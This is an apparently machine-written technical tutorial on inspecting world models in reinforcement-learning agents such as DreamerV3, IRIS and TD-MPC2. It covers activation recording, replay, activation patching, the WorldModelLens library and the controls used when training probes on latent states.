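# Inspecting learned world models: recording, probing, intervention and the limits of each

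## What a world model contains and what can be asked of it

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how its environment will change, usually given the actions the system takes. The whole system is called an agent, a program that receives observations, such as video game frames or readings from a robot's joints, and sends back actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the usual scheme, in which the agent keeps an internal state, updates it with each new observation, and feeds it to a policy, the function that outputs the next action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its actions earn more reward, a number that scores what happens.

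An agent can learn without a world model by acting in the real environment and repeating what works, but this takes a lot of experience. Researchers usually train Atari agents for about 50 million steps, and on a physical robot every step takes time and may break something. A world model lets the agent practise on predicted experience instead. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, trained an agent called IRIS this way with 100,000 real actions per Atari game, roughly two hours of play, and it beat the human score on 10 of 26 games. Other agents use the model to plan by trying out many action sequences in it and carrying out the start of the best one.

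An agent can perform well even with a poor world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested two widely used agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Both could earn high reward while their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The reward does not reveal these errors, and the model's internal numbers cannot be interpreted on their own, so finding out what the model has learned takes separate tools.

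### Origins

According to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), the idea of learning from simulated experience goes back at least to Richard Sutton's Dyna in 1991. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave it its modern form. In its car-racing agent, one network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A second, recurrent network, which carries a memory vector from step to step, predicted the next frame's 32 numbers from the current ones, the memory and the action. A controller with 867 parameters turned the compressed frame and the memory into steering, acceleration and braking. The paper also included an early form of inspection. A controller without access to the memory vector averaged 632 points and wobbled through corners, while one with access averaged 906, so the memory evidently held something useful about the road that the controller used.

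Researchers have also trained probes on game-playing agents such as DQN, which plays Atari, and AlphaZero, which plays board games. A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from another network's frozen activations. The best-known case is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Nonlinear probes recovered the contents of the board's tiles with error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same network with random weights. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe predicted a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

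Linear probes had failed in that study, with errors above 20%, yet *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found linear representations of the board in the same trained network. A probe may therefore fail because of its own limits, even when the network represents the information. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) explains that "world model" in the Othello literature means an internal representation or mapping of the world. Here the term means a model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, which an Othello world model does not have to do.

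### The parts

World model designs differ a good deal, but Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), who built the inspection software WorldModelLens, describe them in *One Lens, Many Worlds* as having a required core and optional extras. The core consists of an encoder and a transition. The encoder turns an observation into a latent state, the vector of internal numbers that summarises the present situation. The transition takes a latent state and usually an action, and returns the next latent state.

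A world model may also have heads, which are networks that read the latent state and output something specific. A decoder outputs an image. A reward head predicts the reward, and a continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on. A value head, or critic, estimates the reward still to come, and an actor outputs an action. Heads make inspection easier because each provides a ready-made readout. For instance, a model without a decoder produces no images of the future it predicts.

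### One time step of a recurrent state-space model

The design that inspection work meets most often is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced it, and Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used it in DreamerV3. Its latent state joins a deterministic memory, h, with a sampled stochastic part, z. Take the game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. At time t the model holds the previous memory, the previous sample and the action just taken, and it computes:

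- Deterministic state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Prior: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The memory update is deterministic. Its result, hₜ, depends on all earlier frames and the latest action, but not on the new frame xₜ. The model uses hₜ alone to output the prior, a probability distribution over the stochastic part that serves as a forecast of where the ball will appear. When the frame arrives, the encoder combines it with hₜ to give the posterior, an updated distribution over the stochastic part. The model then draws a sample zₜ from the posterior. In the standard DreamerV3 set-up that *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) builds on, the stochastic part consists of 32 variables with 32 classes each, so the posterior is 32 lists of 32 probabilities and the sample picks one class from each list. The heads, the actor and the critic all take both hₜ and zₜ as input.

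One time step thus yields four things to record, and the same probe result can mean different things depending on which one is probed. If a probe finds the ball's position in hₜ, that position is a prediction, because the model computes hₜ before it receives the frame. The posterior is computed using the frame, so finding the position there may only show that the encoder extracted it from the image.

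Imagination is the field's name for running this loop without observations. With no frame there is no posterior, so the sample from the prior takes its place in the next memory update:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, ẑₜ, aₜ), with aₜ from the actor.

Repeating this gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted states in which each prediction is an input to the next. A ball that is slightly misplaced at the third step starts the fourth step in the wrong place, and errors can grow from there. DreamerV3 rolls out about 15 steps at a time, starting from states encoded from stored experience, and trains its actor and critic on the results. During real play the actor picks actions directly from the current state, with no lookahead, so the rollouts affect its behaviour only through training.

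### Two measures

Comparing a prior with a posterior requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For distributions q and p over the same classes k,

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(k) ln( q(k) / p(k) ).

The divergence of the posterior q from the prior p measures how far the observation moved the model from its forecast, and is usually called surprise. It is zero when the two agree. If the posterior assigns probability 1 to a class that had probability 1/2 under the prior, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

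DreamerV3 also trains on this divergence, through two loss terms. One pulls the prior towards the posterior. The other, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards the prior, which encourages the latent state to be predictable as well as informative. DreamerV3 switches both terms off when the divergence is below 1 nat. Small surprises are therefore hard to interpret, because training does not penalize them.

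For quantities such as positions, the standard score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

Suppose the ball's true heights in four frames are 10, 20, 30 and 40 pixels. Their mean is 25, and the squared distances from it add up to 500. Predictions of 12, 18, 33 and 39 have squared errors that add up to 18, so R² = 1 − 18/500 = 0.96. Predicting 25 every time gives an R² of 0. Predicting 40, 30, 20 and 10, with the ball moving the wrong way, gives squared errors that add up to 2,000 and an R² of −3. A negative value means the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. R² can be negative even when the predicted motion is right. For example, if every prediction is 30 pixels too high, R² is −6.2.

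### What there is to inspect in other designs

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) arranges world models along a spectrum, from those that preserve the observation faithfully to those that keep only what the task needs. A missing detail may therefore be a flaw in one design and intended in another. The designs also differ in which objects they contain.

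| Model | Summary of the present | Prior and posterior | Picture of the prediction | Source of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent memory and 32 × 32 categorical part | Both | Yes | Actor reading the latent state |
| IRIS | Sequence of image tokens | Predicted token probabilities only | Yes | Actor reading the decoded image |
| STORM | Transformer state and 32 × 32 categorical part | Both | Yes | Actor reading the latent state |
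| DIAMOND | Stack of recent frames | Neither | The prediction is a picture | Actor reading frames |
| TD-MPC2 | One vector | Neither | No | Planner, helped by a learned policy |
| LeWorldModel | One vector per frame | Neither | No | Planner aiming at a goal image |
| V-JEPA 2 (robot version) | Features from a video encoder | Neither | No | Planner aiming at given subgoals |

IRIS predicts frames with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. An encoder converts each frame into a small number of tokens from a learned vocabulary, and the transformer predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time, each conditioned on all earlier tokens and actions. It also predicts the reward and the end of the episode. An inspector can read token probabilities and attention patterns, but the policy receives only the decoded image, not the transformer's internal activations. An edit inside the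 transformer can therefore change the agent's behaviour only if it changes that image.

*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept Dreamer's categorical latent and replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. Its encoder receives only the current frame, as does LeWorldModel's. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is heading, so a probe could find the direction only in the transformer's state. STORM's hₜ includes frame t and the action taken there, whereas DreamerV3's hₜ includes neither, so the same symbol refers to different moments in the two models.

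*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIAMOND, which uses a diffusion model to generate the next frame from a stack of recent frames and actions. The model starts from noise and removes it in three steps. DIAMOND has no compact latent state, but researchers can view each generated frame and record the network's activations at each step. The diffusion model has no memory beyond the stacked frames, so in a version trained on the shooting game Counter-Strike, walking up to a wall could make it generate a different part of the map. A separate network predicts rewards, so DIAMOND can draw a broken brick correctly and still get the points wrong.

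Decoder-free models are the hardest to inspect. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains an encoder and a transition model so that the predicted next latent matches the encoding of the real next observation, and so that reward and value can be predicted from the latent. At each decision, the planner samples action sequences, some of them proposed by a learned policy. It rolls each one out in latent space, scores it by predicted reward plus a final value estimate, and executes the first action of the resulting plan. An inaccurate rollout can therefore lead directly to a bad action, although the policy's proposals may compensate for a weak model.

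*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) also drops rewards. Its model has an encoder, zₜ = enc(oₜ), and a predictor, ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ), trained to make ẑₜ₊₁ match zₜ₊₁. With that objective alone, the encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by mapping every frame to the same vector. A second loss term prevents this collapse by pushing the latents towards a Gaussian distribution. The planner searches for actions whose final predicted latent is close to the encoding of a goal image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same general idea at a much larger scale. Its encoder is trained on internet video, and a version trained on a further 62 hours of robot recordings predicts the effects of actions.

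Much of the research in late 2026 still uses the established designs. *VIGOR* (2026), a method for coping with changes in visual appearance, runs on both TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems. Newer work has turned to joint-embedding models, which predict encodings rather than pixels. One of these, LeWorldModel, has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, which also makes it convenient to inspect.

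### Four questions

Inspecting a world model comes down to four questions about any given piece of information, such as the position of the ball in Breakout:

1. Is the information present in the latent state?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Do the model's predictions move it correctly?
4. Does the agent act on it?

A positive answer to one question about a world model does not settle the others. Suppose a probe recovers the ball's position from a DreamerV3 latent with an R² of 0.95. The position is present, but perhaps only because the decoder needs it to draw the ball. To test whether the model uses it for prediction, one can edit the latent to move the ball left and check whether the next predicted state changes accordingly. Even if it does, the ball may still fall through the paddle in a ten-step rollout, because the model has learned how the ball flies but not how it bounces. The agent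 may play well despite this error, since its actor gets a new frame at every step and may need only the ball's current position. It is also possible for a model to predict bounces perfectly while the actor does not use those predictions.

A world model can fail to encode an object at all. STORM averaged 15.9 points in Breakout, where the human reference is 30.5, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty autoencoders have with a single small moving object. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take more than a game score, such as a probe for the ball.

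There is some evidence that a world model can do well on one test and badly on another. When Alonso and colleagues compared imagined Breakout frames, IRIS's bricks and score changed inconsistently from one frame to the next, yet IRIS agents average 83.7 points in the game. This comparison is only suggestive, because the frames came from models trained on a fixed set of expert play, while the average came from agents that gathered their own data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider provide clearer evidence from world models they deliberately made faulty for the pole-balancing task. In one, they used the true physical state as the latent and added noise to the transitions. Probes scored a perfect R² of 1 throughout, while the reward fell as the rollouts got worse. In another, they kept the transitions exact and corrupted the encoder, and the reward could stay high even as the rollouts stopped matching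 reality.

Each question therefore needs its own experiment. A probe tests whether information is present in the latent state, and editing that state tests whether the model uses the information. Comparing a rollout with what happened under the same actions tests the model's predictions. Testing whether the agent relies on its model requires changing the model or its latent state and observing what the agent does.

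## Recording activations and replaying runs

Each of these experiments starts from a record of what the network computed, and those that edit the latent state also need to change it while the model runs. Researchers do both with hooks. A hook is a function attached to a named point in the network. When the computation reaches that point, the hook receives the activation and can either copy it or return a different value, which the rest of the network then uses. A cache stores each copy under a name.

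TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda created for studying language models, made this method popular. It works with more than 9,000 open models. One call to `run_with_cache` runs a text through the model and returns both the output and the internal activations.

### Why language-model tools fit poorly

A language model processes a text in one pass, so a name such as "attention pattern, layer 5" identifies one activation. A recurrent world model runs the same transition network at every time step, so after 100 steps of Breakout, 100 different activations share one name, and a simple cache keeps only the last. The transition network also runs during imagination, so a recorded hₜ may come from real play or from a rollout, and you can't tell which from its values alone. A world model also takes actions as input, and a language model has no equivalent.

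TransformerLens has experimental support for Mamba, a design that carries a state from token to token, but its maintainers say their benchmark suite does not cover Mamba because of the suite's "transformer-shaped assumptions".

General libraries do better. NDIF's *nnsight*, from a team at Northeastern University, can read and overwrite activations in any model built with PyTorch, the most common neural network framework. It also gives access to each step as a language model generates text, which is close to what a rollout requires. Captum offers attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output. The nnsight team's post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference* describes Penzai as a toolkit for building, editing and visualizing networks in JAX, another framework.

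*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents a library for models with several inputs and outputs, which are common in reinforcement learning. As a demonstration, Poupart trained probes on an agent that balances a double pendulum and has no world model. The probes found more information about the action the agent takes in its policy network than in its value network. Poupart also compares existing libraries, on features chosen to show TDHook's strengths.

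| Library | Runs on | Main use | What a world-model user still has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Language models | Hooks and cache | Support for the model itself, actions and rollouts |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch model | Reading and overwriting activations | Rollouts, and labels for priors and posteriors |
| Captum | Any PyTorch model | More than 35 attribution methods | Interventions and rollouts |
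| Penzai | JAX models | Editing and visualization | Rollouts, and labels for priors and posteriors |
| TDHook | Any PyTorch model | More than 25 methods, plus interventions | Rollouts, and labels for priors and posteriors |

A researcher can already record activations from a PyTorch version of DreamerV3 with a general library, or with PyTorch's own hooks and a step counter. But each group rewrites the same code for each model, and the results are hard to compare.

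### The WorldModelLens interface

WorldModelLens, which Challagundla and colleagues described in June 2026, is an attempt to write that code once. It has three layers. An adapter translates a particular model into a common form, a wrapper called `HookedWorldModel` adds the hooks and the cache, and the analyses work only through the wrapper. Every adapter must provide four methods:

- `encode` takes an observation and the previous state, and returns the posterior and the prior.
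- `transition` takes the memory, the stochastic part and, if the model uses one, an action, and returns the next memory.
- `initial_state` returns the state in which an episode starts.
- `sample_z` draws the stochastic part from the encoder's output.

Five optional methods correspond to the heads: `decode`, `predict_reward`, `predict_continue`, `actor_forward` and `critic_forward`. A capability descriptor with seven yes-or-no fields records which heads a model has, whether it uses actions and whether it was trained by reinforcement learning. Declaring an actor automatically marks the model as using actions, and declaring a reward head marks it as trained by reinforcement learning. The field for actions is still necessary because some agents, such as PlaNet, choose actions by planning and have no actor. An analysis checks the descriptor and skips whatever the model lacks.

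The paper lists nine adapters: three versions of Dreamer, PlaNet, TD-MPC2, IRIS, Decision Transformer, Ha and Schmidhuber's original model, and I-JEPA, which predicts the encodings of hidden parts of an image. The DreamerV3 adapter declares all five heads, and the I-JEPA adapter declares none.

Not all of the analyses apply to every one of these models without modification, although Challagundla and colleagues write that they do. Surprise, for example, requires a prior and a posterior, and TD-MPC2 has neither. None of the seven fields covers this, so the user has to know it. DIAMOND is not on the list. Its only summary of the present is a stack of frames, so it is not obvious what its `encode` method should return.

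*VIScore*, a diagnostic for how well a latent world model will work with a planner, has a similar design but needs only three methods: `encode`, `action_embed` and `predict_next`. This interface takes less work to implement, but it gives no access to activations inside the network.

### Caching, editing, imagining and replaying

In WorldModelLens, `run_with_cache` stores each activation under a name and a time step, so the memory at steps 5 and 6 has separate entries. The cache can hold probability distributions as well as plain numbers, and it computes surprise from the stored prior and posterior. A user can limit a hook to one step or a range of steps and choose whether it runs before or after a component. Short text commands can also make these selections. For example, `t=5.z` selects the stochastic part at step 5, and `z[0:10]` selects its first ten dimensions. In transformer-based models,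 individual attention patterns also have names.

The companion call, `run_with_hooks`, overwrites activations during one run. The replacement can be zero, the original value plus random noise, or a value from another run.

Two further operations, `imagine` and intervention replay, have no counterpart in language-model tools. `imagine` starts a rollout from any chosen state, taking actions from the actor if there is one. Intervention replay runs a recorded trajectory through the model again while hooks overwrite chosen activations. The software labels every trajectory as real, imagined or planned, so users can tell where a recorded state came from.

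The same edit can have very different effects in a replay and in a rollout. Suppose a researcher edits a DreamerV3 latent at step 20 to move the ball left. In a replay, the recorded frame for step 21 shows the ball where it really was, and the encoder may undo the edit immediately. In a rollout from step 20, the model receives no new frames, so the edit carries into later steps. A replay also uses the same recorded frames even if the edit would have changed the actor's action. It can therefore show how an edit changes the model's computation, but not what would have happened in the game.

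The adapter's timing and sampling need checking before anyone relies on its output. DreamerV3's encoder reads the memory hₜ together with frame t, whereas the paper's equations pair frame t with the memory from the previous step and use h for the whole latent state. If the adapter is off by one step, a memory that already includes frame t would look like a prediction of it. For categorical latents, `sample_z` uses Gumbel-softmax, which by default returns a blend of classes that approaches a single class as a temperature setting falls. DreamerV3 picks one class, so blended samples would give its transition function inputs unlike those in training.

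### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another and measures what changes. In Breakout, the clean run might show the ball moving right and the corrupted run the ball moving left. The algorithm that Challagundla and colleagues give goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean observations and cache its activations.
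2. Choose a site, meaning a hook name and a time step, and look up the clean value there.
3. Write a hook that ignores whatever it receives and returns the clean value.
4. Run the model on the corrupted observations with that hook in place.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean output.

The last step requires a single number m that describes the output, such as the ball's horizontal position in the next decoded frame. The recovery rate is then

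recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

Say m is 80 pixels in the clean run and 40 in the corrupted run. If patching the stochastic part gives m = 70, the recovery rate is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75, so patching this site alone restores three quarters of the difference between the runs.

WorldModelLens clamps the result, reporting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. This hides two outcomes:

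| Patched position | Raw rate | Reported rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Most of the difference restored |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | No effect |
| 20 | −0.5 | 0 | Ball moved further from the clean position |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | Exact restoration |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1 | Ball moved past the clean position |

Clamping the rate to between 0 and 1 gives a site where patching does harm the same score as a site where it does nothing, and an overshoot the same score as a perfect repair. An overshoot may mean that the patched value combined badly with the rest of the corrupted state, producing a latent that never occurs in ordinary use. Clamping also distorts averages. If a site has no real effect and four noisy trials give −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the raw mean is 0 but the clamped mean is 0.15. Saving the three values of m avoids these problems because the raw rate can be computed from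 them. They also show when the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly equal, which makes the denominator tiny and the rate meaningless.

The algorithm as printed takes two sets of observations but omits actions and random seeds. Both matter in a world model, because if the two runs use different actions or random draws, part of the difference between them will not be due to the ball.

Some researchers patch in the opposite direction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines activation patching as putting the altered run's activation into the clean run. The two directions can give different results. If DreamerV3 holds the ball's position in both hₜ and zₜ, restoring either one might repair a corrupted prediction, but corrupting only one might do little damage because the other still has the right position. A report of a patching result should therefore state the direction.

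Patching is also slow, because each site needs its own run. Patching 1,536 numbers one at a time at each of 100 steps would take 153,600 runs. Attribution patching, as Poupart explains, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a very small change in each activation. The estimate is only good for the replacement it was built for. *FlyHack* (2026) compared such estimates with exhaustive edits, each replacing one connection's signal with its average, in a vision model based on a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. Estimates built for that replacement had a mean rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects, compared with 0.126 for estimates built for setting the signal to zero.

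### The I-JEPA study

Challagundla and colleagues study only one model in depth, I-JEPA. Its predictor is a transformer that receives the encodings of visible image patches and predicts the encodings of hidden ones. They ask whether the patches that receive the most attention in the predictor also matter most for its prediction.

They measured attention in each layer by reading the weights from the cache. They measured importance with integrated gradients, a method that moves from a baseline input (here the average patch embedding) to the real input in 50 small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. They then compared the two rankings of patches using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero in three of the four layers and modestly positive in the fourth.

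Challagundla and colleagues conclude that the most-attended patches are often not the most causally relevant. This fits earlier warnings about reading attention as explanation, but the result does not establish which patches are causally relevant, because integrated gradients only approximate causal effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), a study of language models, shows that integrated gradients recover the exact patching effect if one component moves from clean to corrupted while all the others stay fixed. If all of them move together, each score also includes interactions between components. The I-JEPA study moved all the patch embeddings together, so these interactions may partly explain the low correlation. Replacing the embedding of one visible patch at a time would measure each patch's effect directly, and WorldModelLens has the functions to do it.

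*reward-lens* (2026), a library for the reward models that score language-model answers, returns attributions and patching results as different object types so that users are less likely to report a contribution as a cause.

The evidence has a larger gap because I-JEPA works on still images and takes no actions. The study therefore tested the hooks, the cache and the attribution code, but not rollouts, imagination or intervention replay, the features that set WorldModelLens apart from general libraries.

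### Speed, and the state of the software

Challagundla and colleagues also timed the I-JEPA adapter. One step took 202.5 milliseconds without instrumentation, 227.4 with the hook points in place but unused, and 1,360.4 with every activation cached. Inactive hooks added about 12% to the step time, and full caching made each step 6.7 times as long. They conclude that hooks can stay in place during training and control, and that full caching is for offline analysis.

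The advice about full caching is sound, but the 12% may not carry over to other models. The paper does not give the hardware, the number of steps averaged or the variation between runs, and it describes the figures as still to be finalized. How the added time scales is also unclear. If the hook layer adds a fixed 25 milliseconds per step, a small model that normally needs 10 milliseconds would take 3.5 times as long.

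The paper calls WorldModelLens alpha software. Some of its adapters re-implement a published architecture without loading the released weights, so findings from them may not hold for the model other researchers use. The documentation is supposed to mark which adapters load released weights. The paper describes the code as open source but gives no link to it, and as of early December 2026 no repository or package page is easy to find, so outsiders cannot easily check the adapters or the timings.

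In a much more ambitious funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, the team promises "production‑grade observability", safety audits of deployed models, and benchmarks for robotics, autonomous driving and scientific simulation. The paper reports none of these audits or benchmarks. Studies of full-scale Dreamer and of the video models V-JEPA and Cosmos were in progress when the paper appeared. For now, WorldModelLens is best treated as a good design for such a tool, and anyone who needs results soon can implement the design with nnsight or plain PyTorch hooks.

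### How much to store

Take a DreamerV3-style model with a memory of 512 numbers and the usual 32 × 32 stochastic part, which makes 1,536 numbers per step. At 4 bytes each, a step takes 6,144 bytes. For 1,000 episodes of 100 steps that comes to

1,536 × 4 × 100 × 1,000 = 614,400,000 bytes, or about 614 MB.

This fits easily on a laptop. Adding the full prior and posterior, with 1,024 probabilities each, raises the total to about 1.43 GB. The sample is 32 choices among 32 classes, so each choice fits in one byte, and the memory and sample together need 208 MB.

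Attention patterns are far larger. A transformer with 10 layers of 4 heads, reading 340 tokens, computes 340 × 340 weights in each head, or about 18 MB per pass in total. WorldModelLens can move cached data from the graphics processor to main memory or to disk, and can store it at half precision. Half precision is usually fine for training probes, but it discards digits needed for an exact replay.

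### What to log for an exact replay

*DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for image generators, logs the model identifier, dataset version, random seeds, data splits and full details of every intervention for each run. A world model needs a longer list:

- the checkpoint, meaning the exact file of trained weights, with the code version, settings and numerical precision
- the observations as the encoder received them, after any resizing or scaling
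- the actions the agent actually took, including any random exploration
- the initial latent state and the points where episodes begin, since the memory resets there
- the sampled latents at every step
- the random seeds and the state of the random number generator
- every hook, with its site, time steps and replacement value

Existing tools can do some of this. For instance, stable-worldmodel, a library for training and evaluating world models, records episodes from an environment to a dataset file.

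The sampled latents are worth recording even when the seeds are logged. A seed reproduces the same samples only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order, and a hook that adds noise draws extra numbers, which shifts all the later draws. Graphics processors can also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the results. Occasionally, such a small difference changes which class is sampled, and the two runs then diverge.

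When a replay includes an edit, the researcher can either reuse the recorded samples for later steps or draw new ones. Reusing them avoids chance differences between the runs, but it blocks any effect the edit would have had through zₜ. Drawing new ones lets that effect through but adds chance variation. Using the same random numbers in both runs reduces this variation. New samples with shared random numbers are better for testing, for example, whether moving the ball changes the next ten predicted states, because the recorded samples would keep returning the ball to its original path.

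A useful check before any edit is to replay the run unchanged and compare every activation with the cache. On the same machine, with the recorded samples, the replayed and cached activations should match exactly or very nearly. A large discrepancy usually means the log is missing something, such as a reset. If an edit's effect is no bigger than the remaining discrepancy, it can't be distinguished from replay error.

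## Training a probe on latent states

Once a run has been recorded, you can test whether the latent state contains a quantity by training a probe, a regression model that predicts the quantity's true value at each time step from the recorded activations. Fitting the probe usually takes minutes. Most of the effort goes into choosing its inputs and ruling out uninteresting reasons for a good score.

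### Choosing the target, the activations and the data

The labels must come from outside the model. Physics simulators provide positions and velocities, and for Atari games researchers read object coordinates from the console's memory. An angle needs two targets, its sine and cosine, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but very different numbers.

The researcher next chooses which layer and which part of the latent state to read. Recording several and reporting all the scores is safest. If the researcher tries 12 layers and reports only the best score, that score will be slightly too high, because it is partly due to luck. Choosing the layer on one set of episodes and scoring it on another avoids this.

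The probed quantity should also vary independently of other quantities in the episodes. A good Breakout agent keeps its paddle under the ball, so a probe trained on its games could score well on the ball's horizontal position by reading the paddle's. Random or noisy play weakens that correlation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider collected 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each with a random policy whose actions drift smoothly, which gave their probes a wide range of states.

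### Splitting by whole episode

Consecutive frames of a game are almost identical, and so are their latent states and labels. Suppose frames 100 and 102 of an episode go into the training set and frame 101 goes into the test set. The probe can then get frame 101 right by memorising its neighbours, even if it has learned nothing that would help with a new episode.

Leakage between adjacent frames can greatly inflate a probe's score when the data is split by frame. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) probed joint-embedding models whose encoder receives one frame at a time, so their latents should contain no information about velocity beyond what position suggests. An early version of the analysis split the data by frame and gave an R² of about 0.86 for velocity. All of that score came from leakage, and the researchers switched to splitting by episode.

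Leakage does not always matter this much. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probed language models for the hidden state of the random process that generated their input. It reports a median R² of 0.986 with randomly split positions, 0.970 with contiguous blocks and 0.976 with entirely new sequences. The models did encode this state, so leakage could add little to the score. A split by frame is therefore most misleading when the model does not encode the quantity being probed.

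The remedy is to put each episode entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used 80% of their episodes for training and 20% for testing. Episodes that start from the same saved state should also stay together, since their first frames are nearly identical. Everything else fitted to data, including the means used to standardize the activations and the probe's settings, should be fitted without the test episodes.

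### A linear probe and a small nonlinear one

The usual linear probe is ridge regression. For latent vectors zᵢ and true values yᵢ, it finds the weights w and constant b that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, with strength λ. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With a very large λ the weights shrink to almost zero and the probe always predicts the mean, which gives an R² near 0. The penalty also depends on the units of the latent numbers. If one varies a hundred times less than another, it needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect on the prediction, and that weight incurs 10,000 times the penalty. Standardizing each latent number first removes this problem.

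λ needs tuning, preferably on a set of training episodes held back for the purpose. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026), a study of planning models, tunes it this way. In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, a pilot probe without regularization, on a TD-MPC2 latent of 768 numbers, gave strongly negative R² for some quantities. Overfitting can easily produce such scores. If the latents are Gaussian and unrelated to the target, ordinary least squares with p latent numbers and n independent frames has an expected test R² of roughly −p/(n − p − 1). With 768 numbers and 2,000 frames that comes to about −0.62. A clearly negative score is thus often a fault in the probe, and tuning λ should bring it back to about 0.

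The second probe is a small neural network, for quantities that the model encodes nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a separate network for each quantity, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. If this network does much better than ridge regression, either the encoding is nonlinear or the probe has computed part of the quantity itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Such a probe could find the ball in a compressed copy of the screen even if the world model had done nothing useful.

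### The controls

A first control is to train the same probe on the model's raw input. A latent state computed from the input cannot contain information about the game that the input lacks, but the model may have made that information easier to read. If a probe on the raw input scores just as well, there is no evidence that the model did so. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) applies this control to a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The paper uses probes on the raw embeddings as a baseline and tests statistically whether probes on later activations reach a higher R². For a model with memory, the fair baseline is often a stack of recent frames and actions, because any memory of earlier frames could give the latent state an advantage over a single frame.

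Training a probe on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, shows how much the probe can decode without any learning by the model. A random network scrambles its input but often preserves much of the information in it, and a random recurrent network keeps traces of earlier frames. Only a score above this baseline is evidence that the model has learned something, which is why the Othello-GPT study included this comparison.

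Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between latents and targets, so a well-tuned probe should get an R² of about 0. A clearly positive score points to a bug, such as scoring the probe on its own training data. The error with shuffled targets can also be used to scale the probe's error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divided each probe's error by the error with shuffled targets and got 0–7% for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities.

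Swapping whole label sequences between episodes tests for leakage between frames, because it preserves the similarity between neighbouring labels that the leak depends on. If a probe still predicts the swapped labels, the split is leaking. Shuffling individual labels destroys that similarity, so it does not detect the leak.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because these categories are random, a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its category. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

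| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the meaningless one. Fewer hidden units, a penalty on the weights and fewer training examples raised selectivity in some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not consistently raise it.

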